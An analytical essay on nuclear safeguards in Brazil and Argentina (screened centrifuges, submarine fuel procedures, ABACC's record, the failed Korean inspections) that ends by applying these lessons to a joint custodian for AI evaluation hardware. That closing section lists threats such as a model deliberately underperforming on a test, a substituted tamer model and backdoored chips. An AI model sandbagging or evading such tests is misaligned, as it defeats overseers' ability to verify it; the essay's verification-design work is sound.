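A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Textbooks explain the principle, but the valuable knowledge is in the engineering, especially how to build a rotor and bearings that can survive years at that speed.

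The Brazilian navy developed its own centrifuges at Aramar and later supplied machines for a commercial plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state. At Aramar the navy put panels around the machines, and inspectors from the IAEA and ABACC worked around the panels. Brazil said it was protecting industrial secrets. This was believable because an IAEA inspector may come from a country that sells enrichment, and ABACC's inspectors at Resende come from Argentina's nuclear industry.

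In 2004, as Resende was preparing to start, Brazil wanted to screen the machines there too. The IAEA asked for more access, and for several months Brazil refused. This was awkward for the IAEA because it was also pressing Iran to open up its centrifuge programme, and Iran could ask for any concession Brazil got. Some outside analysts suspected that Brazil was really hiding where its design had come from.

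IAEA inspectors visited Resende in October 2004, and the two sides agreed on an approach the following month. Inspectors could see the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges, but the centrifuges stayed covered. The plant officially opened in May 2006.

An inspector who can see the machines can count them and estimate from their size how much the plant could produce. An inspector who can see the pipes and valves can look for signs that the plant is making bomb-grade uranium, since the operator would probably have to connect the cascades differently or add a place to draw off the product. If Brazil was going to hide either the machines or the piping, it was better for inspectors that it hid the machines.

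### What the flows reveal

Centrifuges don't create or destroy uranium-235, so inspectors can check a cascade from the outside by weighing the uranium that goes in and comes out and measuring its enrichment. For example, a plant might turn ten tonnes of natural uranium into reactor fuel in a year. The leftover uranium, which has lost much of its uranium-235, is called tails.

| | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
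|---|---|---|---|
| Feed (natural uranium) | 10,000 | 0.711% | 71.1 |
| Product (for reactor fuel) | 1,111 | 4% | 44.4 |
| Tails | 8,889 | 0.3% | 26.7 |

The figures have to satisfy two equations, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

*F = P + W*

*F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W*

F, P and W are the weights of the feed, product and tails, and each x is the share of uranium-235.

If the operator secretly drew off highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, more than a third of the uranium-235 that entered the plant would be missing from the declared product and tails. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of only about 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant, so measurement error could hardly explain the shortfall.

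A cleverer operator would leave the declared uranium alone and bring in some of his own. To see how much he could make, inspectors can use a standard measure of the effort that enrichment takes, called separative work:

*separative work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))*

The imaginary plant's fuel took about 5,900 units of separative work. A kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 193 units with the same tails, so the same machines could make about 30 kilograms of it in a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. They would need less than seven tonnes of natural uranium, which fits in one large transport cylinder. The two equations would still balance, because the inspectors would have measured only the declared cylinders.

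The screens keep the inspectors from knowing the plant's full capacity. If they knew it, they might notice that the plant was making too little fuel for its size. From the declared flows, they can calculate only how much work the machines did on declared uranium, which is the minimum the machines could have done in total. Machines capable of 11,800 units of work could do 5,900 on declared uranium and another 5,900 on uranium hidden from the inspectors.

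Inspectors who can't see the machines therefore have to watch every place where uranium could enter or leave. The shared cameras at Resende and Aramar, seals, environmental samples and unannounced visits all help. The visits have to be frequent enough to catch an operator who feeds 4 percent uranium back into the machines before he can produce a significant quantity. Roughly three-quarters of the enrichment work is already done by then, so the imaginary plant could produce that amount about three months after he had rearranged it.

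Even if all this works, the inspectors have no direct evidence of how good Brazil's centrifuges are or where the design came from. An inspector who has never seen one of the centrifuges would also find it harder to recognise its parts in a workshop or on a list of imports. That matters little for checking Resende, but would matter in a search for a second, secret plant.

### Reading the drawings without keeping them

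The design information a government gives inspectors could reveal as much as the machine itself. Article 7(c) of the Quadripartite Agreement, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, lets a government ask the IAEA to examine design information it regards as particularly sensitive on the government's own premises or on ABACC's. The government doesn't have to hand over a copy, provided the information stays readily available for the IAEA to examine again.

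For example, Brazil could keep a drawing in a safe at Aramar. An IAEA inspector would read it there, compare it with what he was allowed to see of the plant, and leave it behind. If he later suspected that someone had changed the pipework, he could come back and read it again.

The owner could replace the drawing between visits, and an inspector relying only on memory and notes might miss a small alteration. The inspector could guard against this by leaving the drawing in a sealed envelope, or by recording a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone edited it. Article 7(c) doesn't require either precaution.

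Using ABACC's premises is the more interesting option for custody. A Brazilian drawing kept at ABACC's headquarters would be held by both Argentine and Brazilian officials, and the IAEA could read it there without taking it to Vienna. ABACC would then be looking after secret information as well as cameras, though either government may never have trusted it to do so.

Article 7(c) covers design information, so it doesn't by itself entitle a government to put panels around a machine. Other provisions give the panels some support. Article 4(d) refers to the IAEA's duty to preserve technological secrets, and Article 7(b) limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. Article 6 also favours checking the flow of nuclear material with instruments at "certain strategic points", which is roughly what happens at Resende. But the IAEA must still be able to verify that nobody has diverted uranium,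 so a government can't use these articles to hide whatever it likes.

### Fuel for a submarine

A nuclear reactor needs no air, so a submarine powered by one can stay submerged for months. Six countries have nuclear-powered submarines, and all six have nuclear weapons, according to the Brazilian navy journal article *Aplicação de procedimentos especiais de salvaguardas* (2024). Brazil and Australia are the first countries without nuclear weapons to seek nuclear-powered submarines.

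Brazil's submarine would carry conventional weapons. Article III of the Bilateral Agreement explicitly protects the right to build it, because the agreement treats propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy. The navy journal instead calls propulsion a military activity that the rules don't prohibit, which seems more accurate because the submarine is a warship.

The navy wants secrecy because a rival who knew the details of the fuel and the reactor could estimate how long the submarine could operate and how much power it had. An inspector who visited on a regular schedule would also learn when it was in port. Nobody can check the fuel while the submarine is at sea.

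Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets a government replace the ordinary inspection rules with "special procedures" while it uses nuclear material to propel a vehicle, including a submarine or a prototype. The government has to go through several steps:

- It tells the IAEA, through ABACC, what it plans to do.
- It confirms that the plan doesn't conflict with its earlier promises to the IAEA, and that the material won't go into nuclear explosives while the special procedures apply.
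- It makes an arrangement with the IAEA that specifies, as far as possible, when the special procedures apply.
- It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and of any exports.

The ordinary rules apply again as soon as the material returns to another nuclear activity. But the arrangement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge" of the military activity, so the IAEA has to satisfy itself about the uranium without judging the submarine or learning classified details about it.

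ABACC passes on Brazil's notice and takes part in the talks, but Article 13 leaves the arrangement to the IAEA and the government concerned, so Argentina has no formal vote on how Brazil's submarine fuel will be checked.

### Why the special procedures worry people

Brazil plans to fuel its submarine with low enriched uranium, but it also has plants that could enrich the fuel further. Suppose a government declared that it had loaded two tonnes of 7 percent uranium into a submarine. The fuel would contain 140 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly two significant quantities. If the government had put the fuel somewhere else, it could start turning the uranium into bomb material while the inspectors waited for the submarine to refuel. The conversion could take less than a year, and a reactor may run for years before it needs new fuel.

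Inspectors could reduce this risk by watching the fuel go into the reactor and then sealing the reactor. They could check the seal in port and count the fuel when it came out. This resembles the approach at Resende, except that the hidden machine would be the reactor. It would work only if the navy let inspectors close enough to see that the fuel was real, and if nobody could open the reactor without breaking a seal.

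A lot depends on when the special procedures start. Article 13 limits them to the time when the material "is used" for propulsion. On a narrow reading, they would start when workers load the fuel into the reactor. But a government could argue for starting earlier, because the shape and composition of submarine fuel may be secret while it is still in the factory. Each extra stage under special procedures would give the government another chance to divert uranium. Brazil told the IAEA that all the facilities producing the fuel are under IAEA and ABACC safeguards, which is reassuring as long as they stay under the ordinary rules or something nearly as strict.

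Critics also fear the precedent. InDepthNews argues that the arrangements for Brazil and Australia will affect every later country that wants nuclear submarines, and calls them arrangements for the "non-application of safeguards". Brazil prefers the term "special procedures", which Article 13 uses. "Non-application" suggests that inspectors stop checking the material, while "special procedures" could mean that they check it differently.

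South Korea has since shown that the worry about precedents is reasonable. *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?* (이, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the country told the IAEA it intended to make an arrangement for its own planned submarines under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement. In its first report on the plan, which its Board discussed that November, the IAEA said it was satisfied with South Korea's cooperation. South Korean officials expect the technical talks to continue in 2027.

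The countries that negotiated these agreements foresaw naval reactors and provided for them, so defenders of the Brazilian programme answer that it exploits no loophole. But the negotiators left the difficult part, the special procedures, for later, and nobody can say how much assurance those procedures give until they are written.

### Where Brazil's talks stand

Brazil began briefing the inspectors long before it had a submarine. In October 2009 it told ABACC and the IAEA that it planned to build a prototype reactor by 2014 and have a submarine in operation by 2021, according to NTI. It formally requested talks about Article 13 on 10 December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023).

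The most detailed public account of the talks is the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report by its Director General to the Board. Brazil submitted a proposal on 25 May 2022, and discussions with the IAEA and ABACC started the next day. Brazil explained which facilities would take part and which information it considered classified. That autumn IAEA staff visited some of the facilities and then presented their own proposal, designed to protect sensitive information.

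The three parties met four more times between May 2023 and November 2024 and concentrated on the prototype reactor, which the navy is building on land. The IAEA also suggested technical ways of protecting classified information about the fuel, so the parties were evidently already discussing what inspectors may learn at the fuel factory.

Inspectors have visited the prototype during construction to compare it with the design information Brazil provided. Brazil updated that information in September 2024, and that month the inspectors tried out a procedure that the IAEA, ABACC and Brazil had developed to protect sensitive details during these visits. Because ABACC takes part, Argentine engineers have presumably been checking a Brazilian navy reactor. This is probably the arrangement's most impressive example of openness, even if the navy decides what they can see.

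After press reports in March 2024 that France would continue to help with Brazil's submarine programme, the IAEA also wrote to the French government to ask for any relevant information. France replied five months later that its cooperation concerned the conventional parts of the submarines and had begun in 2008. The IAEA relied on France's own Additional Protocol, which obliges France to report certain nuclear activities, because Article 13 gave it no special power to ask.

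At the Board's November 2025 meeting, Japan's representative said that the talks with Brazil had "accelerated" (Shimizu (2025), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). In a 2026 statement published by the EEAS, the European Union said only that consultations on naval propulsion were continuing. There is no public sign that Brazil and the IAEA had finished an arrangement by early December 2026.

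When they do, the Director General will send it to the Board for "appropriate action". Governments may disagree about what that means, because Article 13 rules out approval of the military activity but doesn't clearly stop the Board from rejecting weak inspection terms. Australia, which needs an arrangement for its own submarines, supports sending each one to the Board. *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, opposes "parallel processes" on the grounds that they would expose the IAEA's technical work to political influence. That concern is reasonable, but Australia also has an interest in keeping its own case away from a hostile committee.

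The negotiators have time. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that Brazil now expects its first nuclear submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, in 2038, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The new date is 17 years later than the one Brazil gave in 2009. But the prototype will need an arrangement much sooner, because Article 13 also covers prototypes.

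### The protocol that neither country wanted

The screens and special procedures limit what inspectors see at facilities they already know about, whereas the Additional Protocol is mainly about undeclared nuclear material and activities.

A country with a protocol must declare its mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge rotors. IAEA inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples there.

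Brazil's stated objection is mainly political. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, ten years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Brazil ruled out accepting additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. It also points out that the protocol is voluntary and that two agencies already inspect all its nuclear material.

Secrecy is probably just as important. The Additional Protocol would give inspectors access to research and manufacturing that the Quadripartite Agreement mostly doesn't cover. Panels around a centrifuge cascade wouldn't protect its design if inspectors could visit the workshop that makes the rotors, and the navy would face the same problem with its submarine.

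The protocol does let a government arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment or choosing the route through a building, to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons. Brazil obtained a similar arrangement at Resende, so signing the protocol wouldn't necessarily mean uncovering the centrifuges. But Brazil would have to let inspectors into more buildings and might have to negotiate over the screens in each one.

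Argentina has generally been less hostile to the protocol than Brazil. It has no submarine programme comparable to Brazil's, and its officials have tended to treat the protocol as a joint decision with Brazil. If only Argentina signed, the IAEA would have stronger powers on one side of the border than on the other, which would fit poorly with a joint system. It is unclear whether President Javier Milei's government, which is much closer to Washington, still wants to wait for Brazil.

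Brazil's position appears not to have changed. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists it as having no Additional Protocol. At the Board meeting in November 2025, Shimizu used the agenda item on Brazil's submarine to call the protocol part of "the current verification standard" and to encourage every country to conclude one.

### Did the Nuclear Suppliers Group accept ABACC as a substitute?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of countries that agree on common rules for exporting nuclear equipment. In 2011 it tightened its rules on technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Many members wanted to sell this technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil were both members, and the group makes decisions by consensus, so either could have blocked the change.

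The group found a compromise that let them qualify without a protocol. The rule requires a protocol or, "pending this", appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA that include a regional system of accounting and control. "Pending" suggests that the protocol should still come later. However, NTI summarises the compromise as recognising the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol, and ABACC's supporters often cite it as evidence that the two are equivalent.

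The compromise also applies only to export decisions. It didn't give the IAEA any new information about Argentina or Brazil, or any new right to visit a workshop. Both countries had a veto in the group that agreed other members could sell them sensitive technology, so the agreement is better evidence of how the group bargained than of what inspectors can find.

The quality of ABACC's inspections gives its supporters a better argument. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes Argentina and Brazil as working together under "a strict model" of inspections and other measures. Argentina also has more reason than most countries to worry about a secret Brazilian programme, and its engineers know Brazil's nuclear industry well enough that they might hear of an unusual project before the IAEA does.

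But inspectors can't necessarily inspect a project they have heard about. An ABACC inspector at a fuel factory has no general right to drive across the country and look inside a warehouse. The protocol would also help inspectors find the grounds they need for a special inspection. The two countries' knowledge of each other's activities doesn't reassure anyone who suspects them of collusion either. The critics have the better case on undeclared activities.

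Brazil's lack of a protocol matters more because of its submarine. South Korea is asking for a similar exception, but it has a protocol, and according to 이, the IAEA has concluded every year since 2007 that all of South Korea's nuclear material is in peaceful use. If some fuel spent ten years in a South Korean submarine, out of inspectors' sight, the IAEA would still have a fairly good chance of noticing a secret enrichment plant that could use it. In Brazil, it would have fewer ways of finding one. Brazil is therefore asking other countries to accept less information about its submarine fuel when they already have less information about the rest of its nuclear activities.

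### Finding every way in and out

The experience at Resende suggests that inspectors can verify what a hidden machine produces if they can measure its output and control every path in or out. This works well for uranium because it has weight, emits radiation and has to travel through a pipe or in a container.

Controlling every path uranium could take through a plant is harder than watching the paths on the plan. At Resende, a single unnoticed pipe behind the panels could carry uranium past the scales, however accurate they were. Inspectors therefore need to examine a plant during construction, before panels and concrete cover the places where a pipe might run. If they arrive later, they have to trust the owner's drawings or persuade the owner to remove some of the panels.

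Inspectors are already visiting the submarine's prototype reactor. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the navy intends to test the propulsion plant with steam from a fossil-fuel boiler before running it on nuclear fuel made at Aramar. That gives the inspectors until the fuel arrives to find every route by which it could leave.

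## What does ABACC's record prove, and why has no other pair of rivals copied it?

ABACC has inspected nuclear plants in Argentina and Brazil since 1992 without reporting a diversion by either country. This record doesn't prove that its inspections work, because even a poor inspectorate would find nothing if both countries were honest.

### Thirty clean years

ABACC had carried out more than 3,000 inspections by 2018, and it completed its inspection plan in 2020 despite the pandemic. According to Dunlap, it made 114 inspections and 70 visits to check plant designs that year, slightly more of both than in 2024. But inspectors took only 650 measurements with portable equipment in 2020, compared with 1,581 in 2024.

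The agency has also survived several political upheavals. Collor, one of its founders, lost the presidency in 1992, the year of the first inspections. Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001, and both countries have since alternated between left-wing and right-wing governments. Either country could have withdrawn on six months' notice, but neither did. On 3 November 2026, ABACC hosted the 24th meeting of the Liaison Committee it shares with the IAEA and the two governments.

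The lack of any reported violation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that in any given year there is a probability *p* that one of the governments diverts uranium, and a probability *d* that the inspectors catch it. The chance of 30 years without a reported violation is:

*(1 − p × d)^30*

If *p* is 1 percent, perfect inspectors would have a 74 percent chance of a clean record, and useless inspectors would have a 100 percent chance. If neither government ever tries to cheat, *p* is zero and the record will be clean however good or bad the inspectors are. The record therefore can't show that the inspections are good. The evidence for that is how ABACC works, including its random sampling, its sealed cameras and the IAEA inspectors who measure the same containers.

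Good inspections might also have lowered *p* by deterring a government that was tempted to cheat. Nobody can tell this from the record, because a deterred government looks the same as one that was never tempted. A new agency could learn more about its inspectors by running drills in which a trusted official plants a fake to see whether they find it.

### Did ABACC change anything?

Argentina and Brazil had largely given up on nuclear weapons before ABACC's first inspection. Julio Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, goes further in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (1995), writing that neither country had ever started a weapons programme. He adds that the words "inspection", "control" and "safeguarding" did not appear in any document they signed before 1989. The two countries had built confidence in each other through visits, trade and exchanges of technicians.

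José Goldemberg, a physicist and Brazil's science secretary under Collor, looked for a weapons programme on the president's orders. In the Arms Control Association's *Lessons From the Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2006), he recalls visiting the military laboratories and finding no significant work on producing weapons. He had suspected that the secrecy was a ruse to make the work seem important and justify bigger budgets. The secret programmes then ran short of money. The navy's centre at Aramar dismissed 700 of its 1,600 employees between August 1994 and March 1995, which probably slowed its work more than inspections did.

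Goldemberg's story has changed somewhat over the years. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms*, he revealed in October 1990 that Brazil's military had been secretly trying to build nuclear weapons for 15 years. Perhaps the military wanted nuclear weapons but had made little progress. Either way, ABACC has never had to catch a government determined to build a bomb.

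ABACC arguably mattered because it made the two countries' nuclear commitments harder to reverse. When Menem and Collor approved the common accounting system in November 1990, both faced considerable opposition from armed forces that wanted to keep the military option open, according to the Wisconsin Project. Carasales also describes an active lobby in Brazil against the Quadripartite Agreement. A later president could have quietly reversed a policy that existed only in speeches, but after 1992 a Brazilian president would have had to do so while Argentine engineers were measuring Brazil's uranium.

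Brazil came closest to testing this under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who first took office in 2003. Spektor recounts that Lula's science minister lost his job after saying Brazil should learn how to build nuclear devices. In 2006 the deputy foreign minister questioned whether Brazil would want to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vice-President José Alencar said that a nuclear deterrent would be very valuable to a country with such long borders and so much offshore oil. Brazil was also opening its enrichment plant at Resende, where it kept the centrifuges behind screens.

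Argentina was worried, but responded by proposing more joint projects. Spektor quotes a US embassy cable from December 2009 in which Argentine officials discussed what they would do in the unlikely event that Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapons capacity. They said Argentina would show off advanced peaceful technology instead of building a bomb, and suggested a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

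Argentina would probably not be so relaxed if its engineers had not been visiting Brazilian enrichment plants. Some Argentines opposed signing the Additional Protocol because they thought it would make ABACC redundant and end their only means of "peeping into" Brazil's programme. But Spektor also attributes Argentina's calm to Brazil's budget cuts and the close ties between the two countries' nuclear staff, diplomats and officers. He concludes that the arrangements have managed the two countries' suspicions without removing them.

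ABACC also helped both governments show other countries that their nuclear programs were peaceful, which they badly needed to do. American export controls had kept Brazil's oil company, space institute and universities from receiving high-speed computers they had already bought. Carasales writes that by 1990 both governments understood that other countries would not be satisfied without inspections tied into the international system. ABACC made such inspections easier for Argentina and Brazil to accept.

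*Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina* (Kassenova, 2017) calls ABACC's role in building confidence "indispensable". That seems right for Argentina's confidence in Brazil, but most other countries would have been reassured mainly by the IAEA. ABACC probably didn't prevent a bomb, but it made the existing decision not to build one harder to reverse in secret. It also gave each country a way to check on the other when the other's politicians started talking about weapons.

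### Three conditions

Peixoto and Fernández Moreno, the two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014, named three conditions that had been necessary to found the agency:

- The two countries' nuclear systems had to be technically compatible.
- Their political and military leaders had to have built some confidence in each other.
- Both had to be willing to accept strict inspection.

The directors disagreed about whether anyone else could meet these conditions. Peixoto thought parts of the system could work even in the Middle East. Fernández Moreno was more doubtful because she thought trust had spread from engineers to politicians in a way that was unique to Argentina and Brazil.

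The third condition is nearly circular, since countries that agree to strict inspection are willing to accept it. The directors also derived all three conditions from a single success, so a useful test is to apply them to a pair of countries that attempted the same thing at the same time and failed.

### What went wrong in Korea

On 31 December 1991, 18 days after Argentina and Brazil signed the Quadripartite Agreement, North and South Korea agreed on a declaration to keep their peninsula free of nuclear weapons. They promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel, and to inspect each other. A Joint Nuclear Control Commission would work out the details.

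The inter-Korean commission met 13 times between March 1992 and January 1993, according to the chronology in NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*, but neither side ever inspected anything.

The talks had started fairly well. The United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from the South, and the South had cancelled Team Spirit, its large annual exercise with American forces. In January 1992 the North signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In March the two Koreas planned to write the inspection rules in about two months and begin inspecting within 20 days of finishing them.

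North and South Korea never agreed on which places to inspect. *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (Cheon 2015), an essay from the mid-1990s, sets out both proposals. The South wanted each side to be able to visit 56 places a year, including military bases. Cheon counts 20 military bases among the 56, while NTI's chronology gives 40 inspections of bases and 16 of nuclear sites. For up to 12 special inspections a year, the visiting side would choose the place and give 24 hours' notice, and the other side could not refuse. The North offered its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and in return wanted to inspect every American base in the South at the same time.

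Both governments could call their proposals fair. The South was offering equal numbers of inspections, but the IAEA had been inspecting the South's nuclear plants since 1975, so the North would have gained little by seeing them. The North said it feared American nuclear weapons. Its leader, Kim Il-sung, had claimed in September 1991 that there were more than 1,000 in the South, and he wanted proof that they were gone. The South feared what the North was doing at Yongbyon and what it might be hiding elsewhere.

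Argentina and Brazil could trade inspections more easily than the two Koreas because each was curious about the other's enrichment plant. A visit to Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu was worth roughly as much as a visit to Brazil's at Aramar. In Korea, the places the North most wanted to see also belonged to the United States, which had no seat on the commission.

The wording of the declaration made matters worse. Article 4, in the text published by NTI, provides for inspections of subjects "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". Both governments could accept this sentence because it left open whether a side could refuse an inspection. The North argued that inspections it could not refuse would violate the article, and the wording gave this argument some support. But if each side could refuse any visit, inspectors would never get into a place that the host wanted to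 hide.

The IAEA's arrival gave the North another reason to resist. According to a Reuter report in The Independent, the North "just would not budge" at one failed meeting, held as an international inspection team was arriving in the North. In June 1992 the North said the IAEA's inspections had removed all suspicion, and the South replied that it was more suspicious than ever.

In the autumn the two sides disagreed over who should concede first. The South said it would hold the Team Spirit exercise again unless the North allowed at least one inspection. The North refused to negotiate about anything until the South cancelled the exercise. The commission met for the last time on 25 January 1993.

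By then, the IAEA's measurements at Yongbyon had contradicted the North's account of how much plutonium it had extracted. The North refused the special inspections that the IAEA wanted and, on 12 March, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ABACC has never faced this sort of test. The IAEA's accounting was good enough to expose a false declaration, but the agency couldn't make the North accept the inspections.

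### Would the three conditions have predicted this?

The table shows that Korea failed on all of them. It also includes Argentina and Brazil in 1985, when Brazil was still refusing mutual inspections.

| | Argentina and Brazil, 1985 | Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | The two Koreas, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Separate accounting systems | Common system approved the year before | No common system, and very different nuclear programmes |
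| Political and military confidence | Dam dispute settled, nuclear cooperation since 1980 | Presidents had toured each other's secret plants | First agreements only weeks or months old |
| Willingness to accept strict inspection | Argentina yes, Brazil no | Both | The South wanted far more than the North would allow |

Korea lacked all three conditions, so we can't tell from its failure which matters most. The change in Brazil between 1985 and 1991 is more informative. Argentina and Brazil already had a fair amount of confidence in each other in 1985, but that wasn't enough for them to agree to inspections. By 1991 their engineers had agreed on how to count and classify nuclear material, so the governments knew in some detail what an inspection would involve. Brazil also had new leaders and less money by then, so we can't attribute the change to the technical work alone.

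North and South Korea did this in the opposite order. They promised to inspect each other and set up a commission before they began arguing about what would count as an inspection. A few years of monthly meetings between engineers might have produced better rules for inspecting Yongbyon, but they would not have settled the dispute over American bases.

Cheon offers three explanations: the two Koreas had almost no trust in each other, the North's political system resisted openness of any kind, and neither side had good ways of watching the other from a distance, such as satellites. They therefore had to start with inspections on the ground, the most intrusive method. The United States and the Soviet Union reached that stage only after years of hotlines, notifications and data exchanges.

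His first two explanations are convincing. The North would not even let the South send observers to its military exercises. The third probably matters less, because Argentina and Brazil didn't have much ability to watch each other from a distance either. But their engineers met at conferences and had trained at the same foreign institutions, while the Koreas had no similar ties.

Cheon also suggested a compromise. The South would drop its demand for inspections without a right of refusal, the North would drop its demand to see all the American bases, and both would concentrate on nuclear plants. This might have got inspectors into Yongbyon, but otherwise neither side would have learned much about the places that worried it most.

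The idea of an ABACC for Korea came back in 2018, when the leaders of the two Koreas met for the first time in over a decade. *Nuclear Diplomacy Between Brazil and Argentina* (Kutchesfahani, 2018) recommended regular meetings, including between technical experts, and visits by South Korean and IAEA inspectors to the North's nuclear sites. Kutchesfahani conceded that the comparison was imperfect because North Korea already had nuclear weapons. Inspectors would therefore have had to oversee disarmament, which ABACC has never done. In 2022, Dunlap saw no sign that the North was interested.

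### India, Pakistan and the Middle East

ABACC's supporters have offered the model to other regions for decades. In an interview for Valente's *Nuclear Safeguards System an Example for the World* (2010), Antonio Oliveira, then ABACC's Argentine secretary, recommended it for the Middle East, the Koreas, and India and Pakistan. But he also said that it works well because Argentina and Brazil have very good relations, adding, "We have no conflicts." That explanation makes his recommendation odd, because the places he named do have conflicts.

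India and Pakistan at least have similar nuclear programmes. Dunlap wonders whether ABACC might suit two nuclear-armed rivals better than a pair in which only one has the bomb. He thinks India and Pakistan could probably manage the technical cooperation, and that agreeing to rigorous inspections would be the hardest part. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, much as Menem and Collor told their officials to do in 1990, but they have not inspected each other's installations.

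Goldemberg thinks neighbours have the best chance of controlling each other when neither has the bomb yet. He is probably right, because ABACC's method depends on all nuclear material being in peaceful use. If an ABACC inspector finds that a bomb's worth of uranium has left a civilian plant, something has gone badly wrong. India and Pakistan both make material for weapons without any inspection, so an agency limited to their civilian plants could report perfect compliance while both arsenals grew. Such an agency might still help the two countries build confidence, but it would be much weaker than ABACC.

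The Middle East has the same imbalance as Korea, since Israel is the only country there with nuclear weapons. Israel could hardly open all its nuclear plants to a neighbour without revealing its arsenal, and a neighbour would have little reason to accept inspections that left the arsenal out. Carasales's warning that it is very difficult to build confidence through nuclear measures alone when everything else points to conflict applies here too. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, were negotiating about trade and economic integration at the same time, and hadn't fought a war against each other since the 1820s.

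He writes that it "was too much" for Argentina to accept inspections by Brazil, or the reverse, but that inspectors from a body that belonged to both were acceptable. The engineers who go into Brazilian plants are still Argentines, but they go in as officers of ABACC, so a Brazilian admiral can let them in without appearing to take orders from Buenos Aires. Rivals elsewhere who need to look after equipment together might find a joint agency useful for the same reason, even if each side still sent its own people to check the other's work.

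### The European alternative

Western Europe had a regional nuclear inspectorate long before ABACC existed. Six countries, including France and West Germany, founded Euratom in 1957, and it now covers the whole European Union. Its inspectors work full time for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and unlike ABACC's, they don't answer to national nuclear authorities.

Euratom is also much more powerful than ABACC. Under its treaty, the European Commission can punish a company that breaks the rules and, in serious cases, take away its nuclear material. Euratom legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in civilian use, although companies keep the right to use them. If uranium went missing from a German fuel factory, the European Commission could act without the votes of German officials, while ABACC's Commission could do almost nothing about the same problem in Brazil if its members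 split two against two.

Euratom also shows that a regional inspectorate can include a country with nuclear weapons. It inspects France's civilian nuclear material but not its military material. That works because France's neighbours don't fear its bombs, whereas Pakistan does fear India's.

In principle, Euratom's independence and its power to own property would suit a joint custodian better than ABACC's arrangement. But Euratom's members accepted a supranational authority over their nuclear industries while they were creating a common market, with shared institutions and a court to settle disputes. Rivals are unlikely to give an outside body that much power over their most sensitive technology, and Argentina and Brazil didn't do so even after a decade of cooperation.

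Most countries have preferred something less demanding than either model. Dunlap counts 114 countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose members promise not to have nuclear weapons, compared with two in ABACC. A country in a zone can leave inspections to the IAEA without ever letting a neighbour's engineers into its plants.

This helps explain why ABACC is still the only agency of its kind. Countries that get on well enough to found one can usually join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA inspect them, which is cheaper and convinces more people. Countries that have stayed outside the treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, have built bombs. Argentina and Brazil were unusual in 1991 because they rejected the treaty but were willing to follow most of its rules. More rivals might be in a similar position over AI, which has no equivalent of the treaty or the IAEA.

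## What would AI evaluation hardware need from a joint custodian?

In an AI test, a joint custodian would accept the hardware, confirm that it matches what both sides agreed on, load the model's weights and the test questions, run the test, release only the agreed result, and clear or destroy whatever is left. ABACC and the IAEA already accept and check shared cameras in roughly this way, but they have never had to load two governments' secrets into one machine.

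The model's owner and the tester have different worries at each stage.

| Job | What the model's owner fears | What the tester fears |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the hardware | A chip that secretly copies the weights | A chip that changes the answers |
| Confirm it is as agreed | Someone has added a transmitter or hidden software | The owner's side can forge the machine's identity |
| Load weights and questions | Someone copies the weights on the way in | The owner loads a tamer model, or reads the questions |
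| Run the test | The test code extracts secrets | The model deliberately does badly, or the owner stops the test |
| Release the result | More comes out than both sides agreed | Someone alters or withholds the result |
| Clear what remains | The weights survive on a drive | The questions survive and the owner trains on them |

### Accepting chips that nobody can see inside

Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The custodian could therefore check only a sample of the chips this thoroughly.

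*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians could check a chip by stripping it one layer at a time, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. If the two sides don't trust the designer either, they also have to search the design for backdoors, which are deliberate weaknesses that let an outsider in.

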